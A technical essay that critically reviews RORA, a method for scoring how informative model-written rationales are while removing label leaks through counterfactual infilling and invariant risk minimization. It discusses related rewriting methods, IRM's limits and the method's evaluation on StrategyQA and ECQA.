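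The infiller can also make the opposite mistake and restore a leak. During training, the label in front always agrees with the rest of the text, so a model that ignores the label and relies on the surrounding words can still do well. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *AutoCAD*, met this problem while generating additional training data for classifiers. Their infiller, also a T5 model, reached the requested label in only 42% of cases on SNLI, the inference dataset that e-SNLI adds explanations to. They therefore added a penalty for restoring the original words when a wrong label stands in front:

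$$\mathcal{L}_{UL} = -\sum_{\hat{y} \neq y}\sum_{t} \log\big(1 - P(z_t \mid z_{<t},\, x - z,\, \hat{y})\big)$$

Here z stands for the masked words, x − z for the text around them, y for the correct label and ŷ for each wrong one. The penalty is 2.30 if the infiller gives an original word a probability of 0.9 under a wrong label, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.1. The flip rate rose to 69% with this term in the training objective, but reached only 48% when blanks were placed randomly during training.

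Adding the same penalty to RORA would weaken the protection for harmless words, because the infiller would also be penalised for writing "horses" with False in front. Wen and colleagues warn that penalising words unrelated to the label adds noise. The penalty therefore suits a short list of near-certain leaks, and plain training is better for a long list with many false alarms.

### Other ways to generate rewrites

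*CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023) replaces the gradient ranking of MiCE with a second model that learns which words to mask, up to a fixed share of the text. An infiller then writes the new version without a search. The paper also compares several methods using a classifier that played no part in the editing. In the table, validity is the percentage of rewrites that this classifier assigned to the intended label, and perplexity measures how poorly GPT-2, an older language model, predicts the text.

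| Method | Reviews: validity | Reviews: edit size | Reviews: perplexity | SNLI: validity | SNLI: edit size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human editors | 93.4 | 0.14 | 72.9 | 93.9 | 0.42 |
| Polyjuice | 36.7 | 0.45 | 68.6 | 41.8 | 0.40 |
| MiCE with search | 72.1 | 0.20 | 76.7 | 76.2 | 0.35 |
| MiCE, 50% masked | 83.2 | 0.65 | 89.9 | 84.5 | 0.52 |
| CREST, 30% masked | 75.8 | 0.33 | 67.3 | 75.5 | 0.29 |
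| CREST, 50% masked | 93.2 | 0.66 | 50.7 | 81.2 | 0.41 |

MiCE, which flipped every review in its own test, drops to 72% here. Treviso and colleagues replaced its classifier and switched off a filter, so the two figures aren't fully comparable. Still, a search that stops at the first success will tend to find edits that work on one particular classifier. On reviews, CREST matches the human editors only by changing about two thirds of the text, while the humans changed 14%.

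Polyjuice is GPT-2 fine-tuned on pairs of original and altered sentences. It generates its changes independently of any classifier, as the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains. The user picks a kind of change, and *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) lists eight, including negation, deletion and shuffling. The user can't request a label, which partly explains the low validity. *TIGTEC* (2023) adds that Polyjuice needs altered sentences to train on, which don't exist for every task. RORA's infiller needs only the rationales and their labels.

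A large language model can rewrite the text on request, without extra training. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) compares several ways of prompting for the rewrite. Its own method tests each rewrite on a classifier and, if the prediction hasn't changed, returns the rewrite to the language model with feedback. The table gives the flip rate, which is the percentage of LLaMA 3.3 70B's rewrites that changed BERT's prediction. AG News contains news articles on four topics. For SNLI, the language model edited only the second sentence of each pair.

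| Request | Film reviews | AG News | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the label with a minimal edit | 92.4 | 41.6 | 53.4 |
| The same, with a list of important words | 88.7 | 52.6 | 27.1 |
| Repeated attempts with written feedback | 99.6 | 90.0 | 68.0 |

The list of important words did not help reliably. In a further test of the feedback method with a smaller model, pointing to the most important words rather than the least important ones raised the flip rate by only about 1% on average, although it made the edits 11% smaller. Wang and colleagues observe that language models often rephrase whole sentences instead of changing the listed words. This is a serious drawback for partial rewriting, because a rephrased sentence may lose the reason it gave along with the words that revealed the answer. T5 avoids this problem because it can only fill in the blanks. One could restrict a large language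 model in the same way by asking only for the missing words and having a program insert them.

Asking a model for small edits is not enough, because the edits often fail to change its answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, to predict things like a person's income from a short description, and then to change the description so that their own prediction would flip. On the income data, 97% of the changes worked when the request set no limit on their size, but only 36% worked when the models had to change as little as possible. Without the limit, the models changed more than they needed to. To make a cheap house expensive, for example, o3 chose the highest possible value for every feature in 46% of cases.

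These models are now old, and the studies don't make clear whether newer ones would do better. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) did find one when it compared ten models from two families on film reviews and e-SNLI. Each doubling of a model's size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in how often its edits changed its own prediction. The tasks differ, since hitting the smallest sufficient number in a table requires more precision than swapping a few words in a review.

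Kalyvas and colleagues also had the models name the key evidence before editing it. The edits became smaller and fell more often on words that human annotators had marked as evidence, but they changed the prediction less often. That is a mixed result for explaining a model, but it would suit RORA, where a rewrite has to stay within the flagged words and doesn't have to change the prediction.

### How the judge changes the flip rate

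All of these flip rates depend on who or what decides whether a label has changed. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had five language models rewrite texts from three datasets, then compared the judgments of 15 judge models with those of 90 people. The table gives the percentage of flips that different judges found in the same 45 rewrites per dataset by Qwen2.5-14B.

| Judge | AG News | Film reviews | SNLI |
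|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B itself | 58 | 93 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69 | 98 | 80 |
| BERT, trained on the dataset | 27 | 87 | 73 |
| Phi4-14B | 71 | 93 | 87 |
| Mistral-Large | 62 | 93 | 82 |
| People | 84 | 58 | 100 |

On the news articles, the rewrites appear to fail when judged by BERT but succeed when judged by human readers. On film reviews, the models rate the rewrites far too highly. Across all the experiments, judge models from a different family that had not trained on the dataset agreed with people most often, but even the best judge differed from people by about 23 points on average. Judge models trained specifically on the dataset matched the human verdicts least well, although they were the most accurate on ordinary texts.

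The human figures are an imperfect standard too. Agreement between the annotators was moderate, and a sample of 45 gives a margin of error of up to about 15 points. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues suspect that people accepted every SNLI rewrite because they followed the inserted keywords.

For RORA, it makes more sense to mark the leaks by hand in a sample of rationales, then count how many the infiller changed to suit the new label and how many harmless flagged words it restored. A high flip rate would not be a good sign, since a rewrite that convinces everyone of the wrong answer has probably replaced the reason as well. The test with a fresh explanation-only classifier also works here, using rationales that the infiller has rewritten so that they all point towards True.

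### Four ways a rewrite can fail

**Edits that reach beyond the leak.** MiCE edited a newsgroup post about the history of Shea Stadium, a New York baseball stadium, to move it from the recreation topic to the one that covers atheism. It replaced the names of several teams, producing the "New York Football Atheists". RORA can change only flagged words, but it flags a word wherever it occurs. If "can" is flagged because it tends to go with True, the infiller may write "People cannot ride horses" in the version for False. The central reason then changes along with the leak, so the evaluator learns to ignore both, and a good rationale gets too low a score.

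**Contradictions with the untouched text.** In *Truth or Twist?*, a language model had to rewrite a baseball report as business news. It wrote that the pitcher Randy Johnson "struck out 14 deals in 8 1/3 quarters" and helped to end a losing streak "in the stock market", but it kept the New York Mets as the opponents. A judge model switched between topics before choosing business. In RORA, the rewritten answer is meant to contradict the untouched reasons, but this becomes a problem when the untouched text contains a second leak.

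Rewriting only the flagged words can leave paraphrases of the answer in place. The rationale about the town known for disco describes Rio de Janeiro as a huge seaside city in Brazil, famed for its Copacabana and Ipanema beaches. If the detector flags only the name, the version for New York will place those beaches in New York, and any model that has learned where Copacabana is can still pick the right option. Wang, Wang and Feldhus found a similar fault in simpler prompting methods, which often changed only some of the mentions of a person or organisation.

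A leak can also survive because the detector finds no words to flag. Suppose "Norris rode horses in his films" belongs to a question with the answer True, and "Norris did not ride horses in his films" to one with the answer False. The detector flags "did not" in the second sentence but nothing in the first.

| Correct label | Rewritten towards True | Rewritten towards False |
|---|---|---|
| True | Norris rode horses | Norris rode horses |
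| False | Norris used to ride horses | Norris did not ride horses |

In both versions, "rode" appears with True and "ride" with False. An evaluator can use the verb form to tell True from False in either version, so training it to rely on what the versions share won't remove this leak. To remove it, the detector would have to flag "rode" as well.

**New stylistic cues.** *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) reports that some of Polyjuice's output still contained placeholder words such as BLANK and EMPTY, which had to be deleted before anyone rated the texts. Predictable wording is a subtler trace and harder to delete. In the CREST comparison, the reviews with half of their words masked had a perplexity of 51, which made them more predictable than the human-written originals, at 67. Wen and colleagues point out that human editors leave traces too, because they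 tend to make the same few kinds of edit repeatedly.

RORA rewrites each rationale towards the correct label as well as the wrong ones, so the presence of the infiller's writing alone doesn't reveal the answer. But the infiller trained only on labels that matched the text, so it will often reproduce the original wording when the label is correct and write something more awkward when it isn't. An evaluator could then learn that an awkward argument for False means the answer is True. Comparing the average perplexity of the rewrites for correct and incorrect labels would reveal a large difference in fluency before the evaluator trains on them.

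## Training an evaluator to ignore the rewritten words

The evaluator trains on the infiller's output. In a True/False task, two questions give four training examples, and the evaluator must predict the correct label whichever label the rationale supports.

| Question | Correct label | Rewritten towards | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could Chuck Norris ride a horse? | True | True | People can ride horses. The answer is True. |
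| Could Chuck Norris ride a horse? | True | False | People can ride horses. The answer is False. |
| Did Aristotle use a laptop? | False | True | Aristotle died in 322 BC. The answer is True. |
| Did Aristotle use a laptop? | False | False | Aristotle died in 322 BC. The answer is False. |

"The answer is True" appears once with the correct label True and once with False, so it predicts the correct label no better than chance. The facts still support the correct label in all four rows.

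Infillers sometimes restore the original answer when they should replace it, so ordinary training on the pooled examples is not enough. If the infiller never failed, the last word would agree with the correct label half the time, and a model would gain nothing from using it. But if the infiller fails in one in five rewrites towards the wrong label, the last word agrees with the correct label in 60% of the pooled examples, and an evaluator trained only to minimise its errors will use it. RORA adds a penalty to the training objective that is meant to discourage this.

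### Learning what holds in every environment

The penalty comes from invariant risk minimization (IRM). *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) explains the method with photographs of cows and camels. Most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts, so a network can tell them apart by the background and then fail on a cow on a beach. If the photographs come from two countries, with pasture behind 80% of the cows in one and 90% in the other, the link between cows and green backgrounds varies between them, but a cow's shape identifies it equally well in both. The paper calls each set of data collected under its own conditions an environment. Shuffling the environments together, as is usual, discards the information about which correlations vary.

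Ideally, the model would find a representation of the input for which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every environment. Searching for it directly is hard, because each candidate representation requires solving a separate optimisation problem per environment. The practical version, IRMv1, uses a penalty instead:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big)$$

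Φ is the whole model, which gives each label a score (a logit), and R^e(Φ) is its average loss in environment e. The sum of these losses is the ordinary training objective. In the second term, the penalty, w multiplies all of the model's scores. w is fixed at 1, but the gradient with respect to w shows whether making the model slightly more or less confident would lower the loss in environment e. A gradient of zero means that the model's overall confidence is right for that environment. λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the loss.

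Dranker, He and Belinkov show the effect with a toy experiment in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*. Each input is a pair of letters, and the label depends on whether they are the same. The researchers flipped some of the labels, so this rule is right only 75% of the time. They also appended a third letter that agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, much like an added "The answer is True".

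A model that relies on the appended letter does best on the pooled data by giving its predictions a probability of 0.85. That is too low for one environment and too high for the other, so the gradients are about −0.087 and +0.087. A model that relies on the rule can use 0.75 in both environments, so its gradients are zero. The table adds up both terms of the objective for these two models, using natural logarithms.

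| λ | Objective with the appended letter | Objective with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 2.35 | 1.12 |

Without the penalty, training favors the appended letter over the rule. It still does at λ = 10, and it favors the rule only when λ is above about 19. In the actual experiment, ordinary training reached 85.3% accuracy on the training data and 0% on test data where the appended letter was always wrong. IRM reached 75.4% on the training data and 100% on the test data.

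### The version for models that write their answer

Jiang and colleagues apply this objective directly to DeBERTa, which chooses from a fixed set of labels. T5 writes its answer as text and can give some probability to strings that are not labels, so they changed the second term, the penalty, for T5. The loss still uses the probability of the correct string among all possible strings, which trains T5 to write one of the labels. The penalty uses that probability divided by the total for all valid labels. If the correct label is True and T5 gives "True" 0.60, "False" 0.20 and everything else 0.20, the loss is −ln 0.60, but the penalty uses 0.60/0.80 = 0.75.

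The published formula for this variant omits w from the expression whose gradient it takes and shows no average over examples inside the square. A reimplementation should restore both. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that squaring each example's gradient before averaging never gives a smaller penalty than averaging first, and they deliberately square first in a different method. Squaring first could do harm here. In the toy experiment, the rule's penalty is zero when the gradients are averaged first but 0.23 per environment when they are squared first, because the individual gradients no longer cancel. At λ = 10, this would add 2.3 to a loss of 0.56.

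The penalty also depends on how one divides the rewritten data into environments, even though the pooled data stay the same. Jiang and colleagues define one environment per target label, so every rationale in an environment points towards the same answer. But they also describe the environments as factual and counterfactual data, which suggests separating rewrites that agree with the correct label from those that don't. The table assumes that one in five rewrites towards the wrong label fails, equally often for both labels, and that the evaluator relies only on the last word.

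| Division into environments | Last word is right in the first | Last word is right in the second | Penalty at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the label aimed at | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| By agreement with the correct label | 100% | 20% | 0.53 |

Using the last word lowers the loss by 0.04 in total, so with the second division the penalty easily outweighs the benefit. With the first, the two environments are mirror images, and the evaluator's confidence is right on average in both. The IRMv1 penalty depends only on this overall confidence, so it is zero despite the leak. The original, stricter form of IRM would detect the leak, because a remaining "False" always means that the correct label is False in the environment aimed at True, but is right only 56% of the time in the other. Real infillers rarely fail equally often in both directions, so the penalty would seldom be exactly zero with the first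 division, but the second is safer.

### Why a masked copy does not help as an environment

Jiang and colleagues construct a small example to show that the evaluator can keep using the leak in a simpler setup without the infiller, where the original rationales are one environment and a copy with blanks is the other.

In the paper's example, the leaking part of a rationale is True, False or a blank. If it is True or False, it always gives the correct label. If it is blank, the label is True 90% of the time when the remaining reasons match the question, and always False when they don't.

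The paper defines both environments identically, with the leak blanked out in each. This is apparently a mistake, because the same appendix introduces them as the original data and the masked data, and the argument only works if they are. As intended, the leak is always visible in the first environment and always blank in the second. A single predictor is then optimal in both.

| Leaking part | Do the reasons match the question? | Environment | Predicted probability of True | Average loss |
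|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Either way | Original | 1 | 0 |
| False | Either way | Original | 0 | 0 |
| Blank | Yes | Masked | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| Blank | No | Masked | 0 | 0 |

This predictor relies on the leaked answer whenever it is visible and uses the reasons only when it is not. The penalty doesn't discourage this, because changing the predictor's confidence would not improve it in either environment. On unedited rationales, the predictor would assign zero loss to those that leak the answer and score them above those with only good reasons, which is the fault the method is supposed to correct.

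Arjovsky and colleagues' definition of invariance requires the label to be equally likely in every environment for the same value of the representation. This can be tested only for values that occur in more than one environment. A visible "True" never occurs in the masked data, so that data can't show that the word is an unreliable guide to the label. Counterfactual rewriting provides this evidence by putting "The answer is True" beside questions whose correct label is False.

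The infiller's awkward wording could bring the problem back, especially if the training data includes the original dataset, which Jiang and colleagues say is an option. Untouched human text would then point to the correct label and infilled text to the wrong one, so an evaluator could learn to trust the stated answer only when the text is fluent. Because all test rationales are untouched, it would trust the answer whenever a rationale leaks it.

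### The score

The evaluator's score needs a comparison, so Jiang and colleagues train a second model, Θ, on the questions with an empty placeholder instead of the rationale. It trains without the penalty, and one such model serves for every type of rationale in a dataset. The RORA score is the mean difference in log-probability between the two models on the test data:

$$\hat{S}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,r,y)\sim D_{\text{test}}}\big[\log p_\Phi(y \mid x, r) - \log p_\Theta(y \mid x, \varnothing)\big]$$

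If the evaluator gives the correct label a probability of 0.80 and the question-only model gives it 0.55, the rationale scores ln(0.80/0.55) = 0.375 nats. The score is in nats because it uses the natural logarithm.

The test rationales are unedited, so the horse rationale still contains "The answer is True." The evaluator should give that sentence no weight, but if it has only partly learned to ignore such leaks, the sentence still raises the score.

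### The strength of the penalty

Jiang and colleagues set λ to 10 for both evaluators. They trained each with a learning rate of 0.0001 and batches of 64 for at most 20 passes through the data, stopping early if the evaluator no longer improved. They also tried seven values of λ from 1 to 1,000 on StrategyQA, but only with DeBERTa.

As λ rose from 1 to 20, the score for the facts followed by the answer converged with the score for the facts alone, and both stayed above the scores for the bare answer and the restated question. When λ exceeded 100, the scores fell towards zero. The rationales from four language models kept their expected order over a wide range of values in between. The setting of 10 lies in the range where the two scores are still converging. There is no such sweep for T5.

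The collapse at large values of λ probably happens because a model that gives all labels the same score has a penalty of zero, since multiplying equal scores by w doesn't change its predictions. Its loss in a True/False task is 0.69 per environment, and once λ is large enough, this is lower than the combined loss and penalty of any useful but imperfect predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss such a null predictor and expect the loss term to rule it out, but Dranker and colleagues found runs that ended near chance on both the training and the validation data.

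In RORA, a collapsed evaluator assigns a probability of 0.5 to both True and False. The question-only model does little better on StrategyQA, so the score is close to zero whatever the rationale contains. If the question-only model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.55, the score is slightly negative, at −0.10. A score near zero is evidence of an empty rationale only if the evaluator still predicts well above chance on its training data.

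Less extreme values of λ can also remove useful information. *DivIL* (2025) argues that strong penalties of this kind can suppress features that hold in every environment, which it calls over-invariance. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, analyse the opposite problem, where a shortcut survives the penalty. They predict that IRM gradually weakens a shortcut but never fully removes it at any finite λ, and that large values can cause sharp drops. Their experiments with small networks matched these predictions.

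*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off by inserting actors' names into film reviews. In training, Morgan Freeman usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. The last column below gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding the misleading name to a test review.

| Training | Accuracy on all test reviews (%) | Loss from a misleading name |
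|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9 | 18.6 |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 74.5 | 14.6 |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 70.4 | 4.9 |

At λ = 10, most of the sensitivity to the names remained. The 4.9 makes the result look somewhat better than it is, because opposite effects in positive and negative reviews partly cancel. The right λ depends on the data, so RORA's value of 10 isn't a safe default for other datasets. One could choose λ for a new dataset by adding a known leak to some good rationales and raising λ until the leak no longer changes their score, while checking that the score of the original rationales doesn't drop sharply.

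### Criticisms of invariant risk minimization

Theorists have questioned whether the penalty works as intended. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that in a linear setting the number of environments must exceed the number of varying features. Otherwise, a solution that uses some of those features scores better on the objective than one that uses none.

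For example, suppose one leak has strength 1 in the first environment and 3 in the second, while another has strengths 3 and 1. Their sum has strength 4 in both environments, so it looks like a stable reason. RORA has only two environments in a True/False task, while rationales can leak in many ways. Leaks could offset each other like this if the infiller replaces one kind better when writing towards True and another kind better when writing towards False.

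For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the shortcuts on almost all of the training data but uses them on sufficiently different data. This behavior barely affects the penalty. If the shortcuts are reversed in the new data, the predictor can do far worse than chance.

This second result is less of a problem for RORA than for the uses Arjovsky and colleagues designed IRM for. The unedited test rationales closely resemble the training rationales rewritten towards the correct label, so RORA's evaluator isn't tested on an unknown kind of text. But Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that when the training environments cover the test data, ordinary training should do just as well. By that argument, most of RORA's protection comes from the rewriting, and the penalty only helps with what the infiller missed.

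Dranker and colleagues also found limited gains on natural language inference. They put a marker before the second sentence of each SNLI pair and fine-tuned BERT. The marker named the correct label in 70% of cases in one environment and 90% in the other. The table gives percent accuracy on test sets that varied in how often the marker was right.

| Marker is right in | Ordinary training without markers | Ordinary training with markers | IRM with markers |
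|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of cases | 90.0 | 93.5 | 92.3 |
| 33% | 89.3 | 85.2 | 87.2 |
| 0% | 88.9 | 79.2 | 83.5 |

When the marker was always wrong, IRM recovered less than half of the accuracy lost because of it. The marker is about as explicit as "The answer is True", so the penalty alone can't be relied on to remove even a blatant leak. This is partly because the sentences predicted the label better than the marker did, so even ordinary training did not depend much on the marker.

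The gains were even smaller for shortcuts that occur naturally in the data, such as wording in the second sentence that hints at the label. IRM raised accuracy from 62.6% to 65.1% where this wording was misleading, but lowered it from 97.4% to 91.4% where the wording was helpful. IRM did no better than ordinary training on two outside test sets.

Dranker and colleagues found that IRM works best when the shortcut is strong and common and the dataset is large. RORA's planted leaks are strong and common, since every rationale of the leaking type contains one and, before the rewriting, it always points to the correct answer. Dataset size is a problem, because IRM was unstable in the experiments with natural shortcuts even with around 100,000 examples, and StrategyQA has fewer than 3,000 questions. Results also varied widely with the random seed, and Jiang and colleagues report a single score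 for each type of rationale, without a spread over seeds.

A theorem by Yoshida and Slavakis shows that if the training loss is low, the penalty must be low too, whether the model relies on reasons or on shortcuts. This is another reason to worry about small datasets, because a large model can memorise a few thousand questions. Once it gives every correct label a probability of 0.999, each example's gradient is about −0.007 and the squared penalty is about 0.00005, which is negligible even at λ = 1,000. The penalty can only work while the evaluator is still making errors, which is a further reason to stop training early.

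More recent results are more favourable. Grunenwald and colleagues tested three ways a shortcut can arise, on three datasets each. When the shortcut was reversed at test time, IRM beat ordinary training in all nine cases, by 7 to 58 percentage points. On data like the training data, it scored 2 to 12 points lower. In the setup most like label leakage, the researchers inserted a label-dependent word throughout the text. The word agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and never at test time.

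| Dataset | Ordinary training (%) | IRM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Book reviews, helpful or not | 11.7 | 67.2 |
| News topics | 41.7 | 79.8 |
| Film plots, thriller or romance | 14.7 | 72.8 |

These gains are much larger than those of Dranker and colleagues, probably for two reasons. Grunenwald and colleagues made 20% of the labels wrong before inserting the word, so the word predicted the labels better than the real content did. They also trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model, and a linear layer can memorise much less. RORA resembles the Grunenwald experiment in having a very strong clue, because a stated answer predicts the label far better than a few facts do. However, its large evaluators are closer to the fine-tuned BERT of Dranker and colleagues.

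Grunenwald and colleagues also varied the difference between the environments. With no difference, IRM was no better than ordinary training, and it tended to improve as the difference grew. This is encouraging for RORA, where successful rewriting can change a leak from always indicating the right answer to always indicating the wrong one. However, no value of λ will remove a leak that the detector missed.

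### What the ablation leaves open

An ablation removes part of a method to measure how much that part contributes. Jiang and colleagues remove the attribution, the rewriting and the penalty all at once, leaving only the plain with/without test. Their ablation shows that the three stages together make a large difference to the scores of leaking rationales, but not how much each stage contributes.

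The sweep over λ is the only evidence about the penalty alone. The detector and the infiller stayed the same while λ changed, so the convergence between λ = 1 and λ = 20 suggests that the penalty removes some leakage left by the rewriting. However, the sweep starts at 1, where the penalty is already active, and covers only one evaluator on one dataset.

An easy experiment is missing, which is to train the same evaluator on the same rewritten rationales with λ = 0 and λ = 10, using several random seeds for each. If adding "The answer is True" no longer raised the score at λ = 0, ordinary training would be enough, and there would be no need to choose λ or risk collapse. A second comparison, flagging random words instead of those the detector chose, would show how much the attribution contributes.

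## Checking the procedure with planted leaks and human ratings

Nobody knows exactly how informative a rationale is, so there are no correct values to compare RORA's scores with. Researchers can instead plant a leak and decide in advance what good scores should look like. Jiang and colleagues do this by creating the same four versions for every question as for the horse rationale. To pass their test, human-written rationales should score about the same with and without an added sentence that states the answer, and both should score well above the restated question and the bare answer.

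Neither condition is enough alone. A collapsed evaluator meets the first perfectly because all its scores are the same. A score that penalised any text containing its answer could rank the human facts above the bare answer, but it would also lower the score of a good rationale for ending in "The answer is True".

The test suits only measures of informativeness. A measure of agreement with the label, such as Chan and colleagues want, should fail it.

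### Results on True/False questions

The table gives average scores on the 229 StrategyQA test questions. The ablated version is the plain with/without test. The measures have different scales, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Measure | Human facts | Facts plus answer | Question restated | Bare answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA, T5 evaluator | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
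| RORA, DeBERTa evaluator | 0.381 | 0.348 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| RORA, ablated (T5) | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| RQ | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

Only the two full versions of RORA pass. With T5, the full procedure lowers the score of the bare answer by 94% and the restated question by 91%, but the human facts by only 5%. This is the best evidence for the method, because a correction that merely weakened the evaluator would have lowered all the scores.

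DeBERTa passes more clearly than T5. With T5, the bare answer scores a third as high as the human facts, compared with about 6% as high with DeBERTa. The T5 scores are also small in absolute terms. A score of 0.115 corresponds to raising the probability of the correct label from 0.50 to 0.56, while 0.381 corresponds to raising it to 0.73.

Small differences are hard to interpret because Jiang and colleagues give no error bars. If the gains on single questions had a standard deviation of 0.5, an average over 229 questions would have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.065. With T5, the gap between the facts and the restated question is 0.072. Comparing the two versions question by question would probably give a narrower margin, because both use the same questions.

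Each version of the rationale also has its own evaluator, so two similar averages do not prove that the evaluator trained on facts plus answer does not use the answer. It might use the facts less and make up the difference with what is left of the leak. A more direct check would reverse the last sentence of that evaluator's test rationales, changing "The answer is True" to "The answer is False". If the evaluator does not use that sentence, its score should stay the same.

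The added answer is also about the easiest leak to find. It has the same wording every time, occurs in every rationale, and stands apart from the reasons. Real leaks are often paraphrases or stock phrases and may affect only some rationales. The restated question is a harder case and causes more trouble on the multiple-choice questions.

### Results on multiple-choice questions

Jiang and colleagues repeated the test on ECQA's commonsense questions and also scored the human rationales from CoS-E.

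| Measure | ECQA, human | ECQA plus answer | Question restated | Bare answer | CoS-E, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 1.30 | 1.33 | 0.325 | 0.025 | 0.398 |
| REV | 0.284 | 0.271 | 0.013 | −0.010 | 0.128 |
| LAS | 0.365 | 0.373 | 0.425 | 0.506 | 0.198 |
| RQ | 0.425 | 0.432 | 0.402 | 0.432 | 0.235 |

RORA again gives nearly the same score to the human rationales with and without the answer, and almost nothing to the bare answer. But the restated question scores 0.325, thirteen times as much as the bare answer. Jiang and colleagues call both scores "fairly low". They are low compared with ECQA's 1.30, but CoS-E's human rationales score only 0.398. A restated question like "Rio de Janeiro is known for disco" therefore scores about 80% as high as a typical CoS-E explanation, even though it gives no reason for the answer.

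Jiang and colleagues conclude that CoS-E's rationales are worse than ECQA's, which agrees with earlier human judgments. This is plausible, and the gap between 0.398 and 1.30 is large. But we can't tell from the score whether CoS-E's rationales contain some real reasons or mostly restate the question. Subtracting 0.325 from 0.398 wouldn't tell us either, because the two numbers come from separately trained evaluators and the rationales may leak to different degrees.

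The infiller may explain why the restated question keeps so much of its score. Any option fits in "The answer is [A]", so the infiller can easily write the requested one. But "hotel" would sound odd in "[A] is known for disco", so the infiller may write "Rio de Janeiro" even when the label is "hotel", which leaves the leak in place. Counting how often the infiller writes the requested option in each version would test this explanation.

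REV also orders the ECQA rationales sensibly. Jiang and colleagues explain that when the options keep changing, the rationale alone does not fully determine the label. The rationale is all that REV's evaluator sees of their data. This explanation fits the restated question, which only repeats REV's baseline statement, but it fits the bare answer less well, because "The answer is Rio de Janeiro" shows which words of the baseline statement are the label. One possible reason for the score of −0.010 is that REV's evaluator, which Chen and colleagues trained on human-written rationales, never learned to use such a sentence. If so, REV's sensible ordering is partly luck, and a different training set could change the result.

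LAS and RQ fail on ECQA as they did on StrategyQA. LAS gives the bare answer its highest score, and RQ scores it the same as a full human explanation that ends with the answer.

### What the human raters judged

The planted versions show whether a score separates reasons from leaks, but not whether it ranks ordinary rationales sensibly. To test this, Jiang and colleagues gave four language models the 229 StrategyQA questions with their answers and had each model write a rationale for every question. They collected three ratings for each of the 916 rationales from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks.

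Raters first decided whether the rationale justified the answer. A "no" counted as −1. Raters who chose "yes" then judged how much information the rationale added beyond the question and answer: none (0), little (1), some (2) or sufficient (3). The table compares the average ratings with the automatic scores. Its last column gives the correlation, calculated from the published figures, between each row's four averages and the four human averages.

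| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama2-7B | Flan-T5 Large | Correlation with human averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 2.69 | 2.32 | 1.16 | 0.39 | |
| RORA, T5 evaluator | 0.283 | 0.253 | 0.100 | 0.061 | 0.99 |
| RORA, DeBERTa evaluator | 0.474 | 0.459 | 0.232 | 0.132 | 0.99 |
| RORA, ablated (T5) | 0.501 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.102 | 0.98 |
| RQ | 0.316 | 0.311 | 0.121 | 0.071 | 0.98 |
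| LAS | 0.161 | 0.215 | 0.084 | 0.027 | 0.92 |
| REV | −0.066 | −0.083 | −0.035 | −0.013 | −0.93 |

RORA ranks the four models in the same order as the human raters, but so do RQ and the ablated version, which both failed the planted-leak test badly. The ranking therefore doesn't show that removing leaks improved the score. With two strong models and two weak ones, many measures that respond to useful content would get the order right. Jiang and colleagues argue that RORA's scores are closer to the human ratings, but a difference between 0.99 and 0.98 over four data points means very little.

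The correlations for single rationales are more informative. Jiang and colleagues report 0.36 and 0.37 for RORA, compared with 0.05 and 0.03 for REV. A correlation of 0.36 means the score accounts for about 13% of the variation in the ratings. If scores and ratings are roughly normally distributed, the higher-scoring of two random rationales would also have the higher human rating about 62% of the time. For REV, the figure would be 51 or 52%. RORA's scores are thus useful for comparing large sets of rationales, but not for deciding which of two explanations to show a user.

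The true relationship could be stronger or weaker than 0.36. Noise in the ratings lowers the measured correlation, and Jiang and colleagues do not report how well the raters agreed. If the averages of three ratings had a reliability of 0.6, even a perfect score could correlate with them at only 0.77, and the measured 0.36 would imply a true correlation of about 0.46.

If the correlation is calculated across all four models together, differences between the models raise it. Suppose that the scores of single rationales have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the ratings one of 1.4. The differences between the four models' averages would then produce a correlation of about 0.15, even if RORA's scores did not separate good GPT-4 rationales from bad ones. Anyone repeating the study should therefore also calculate the correlation within each model's rationales.

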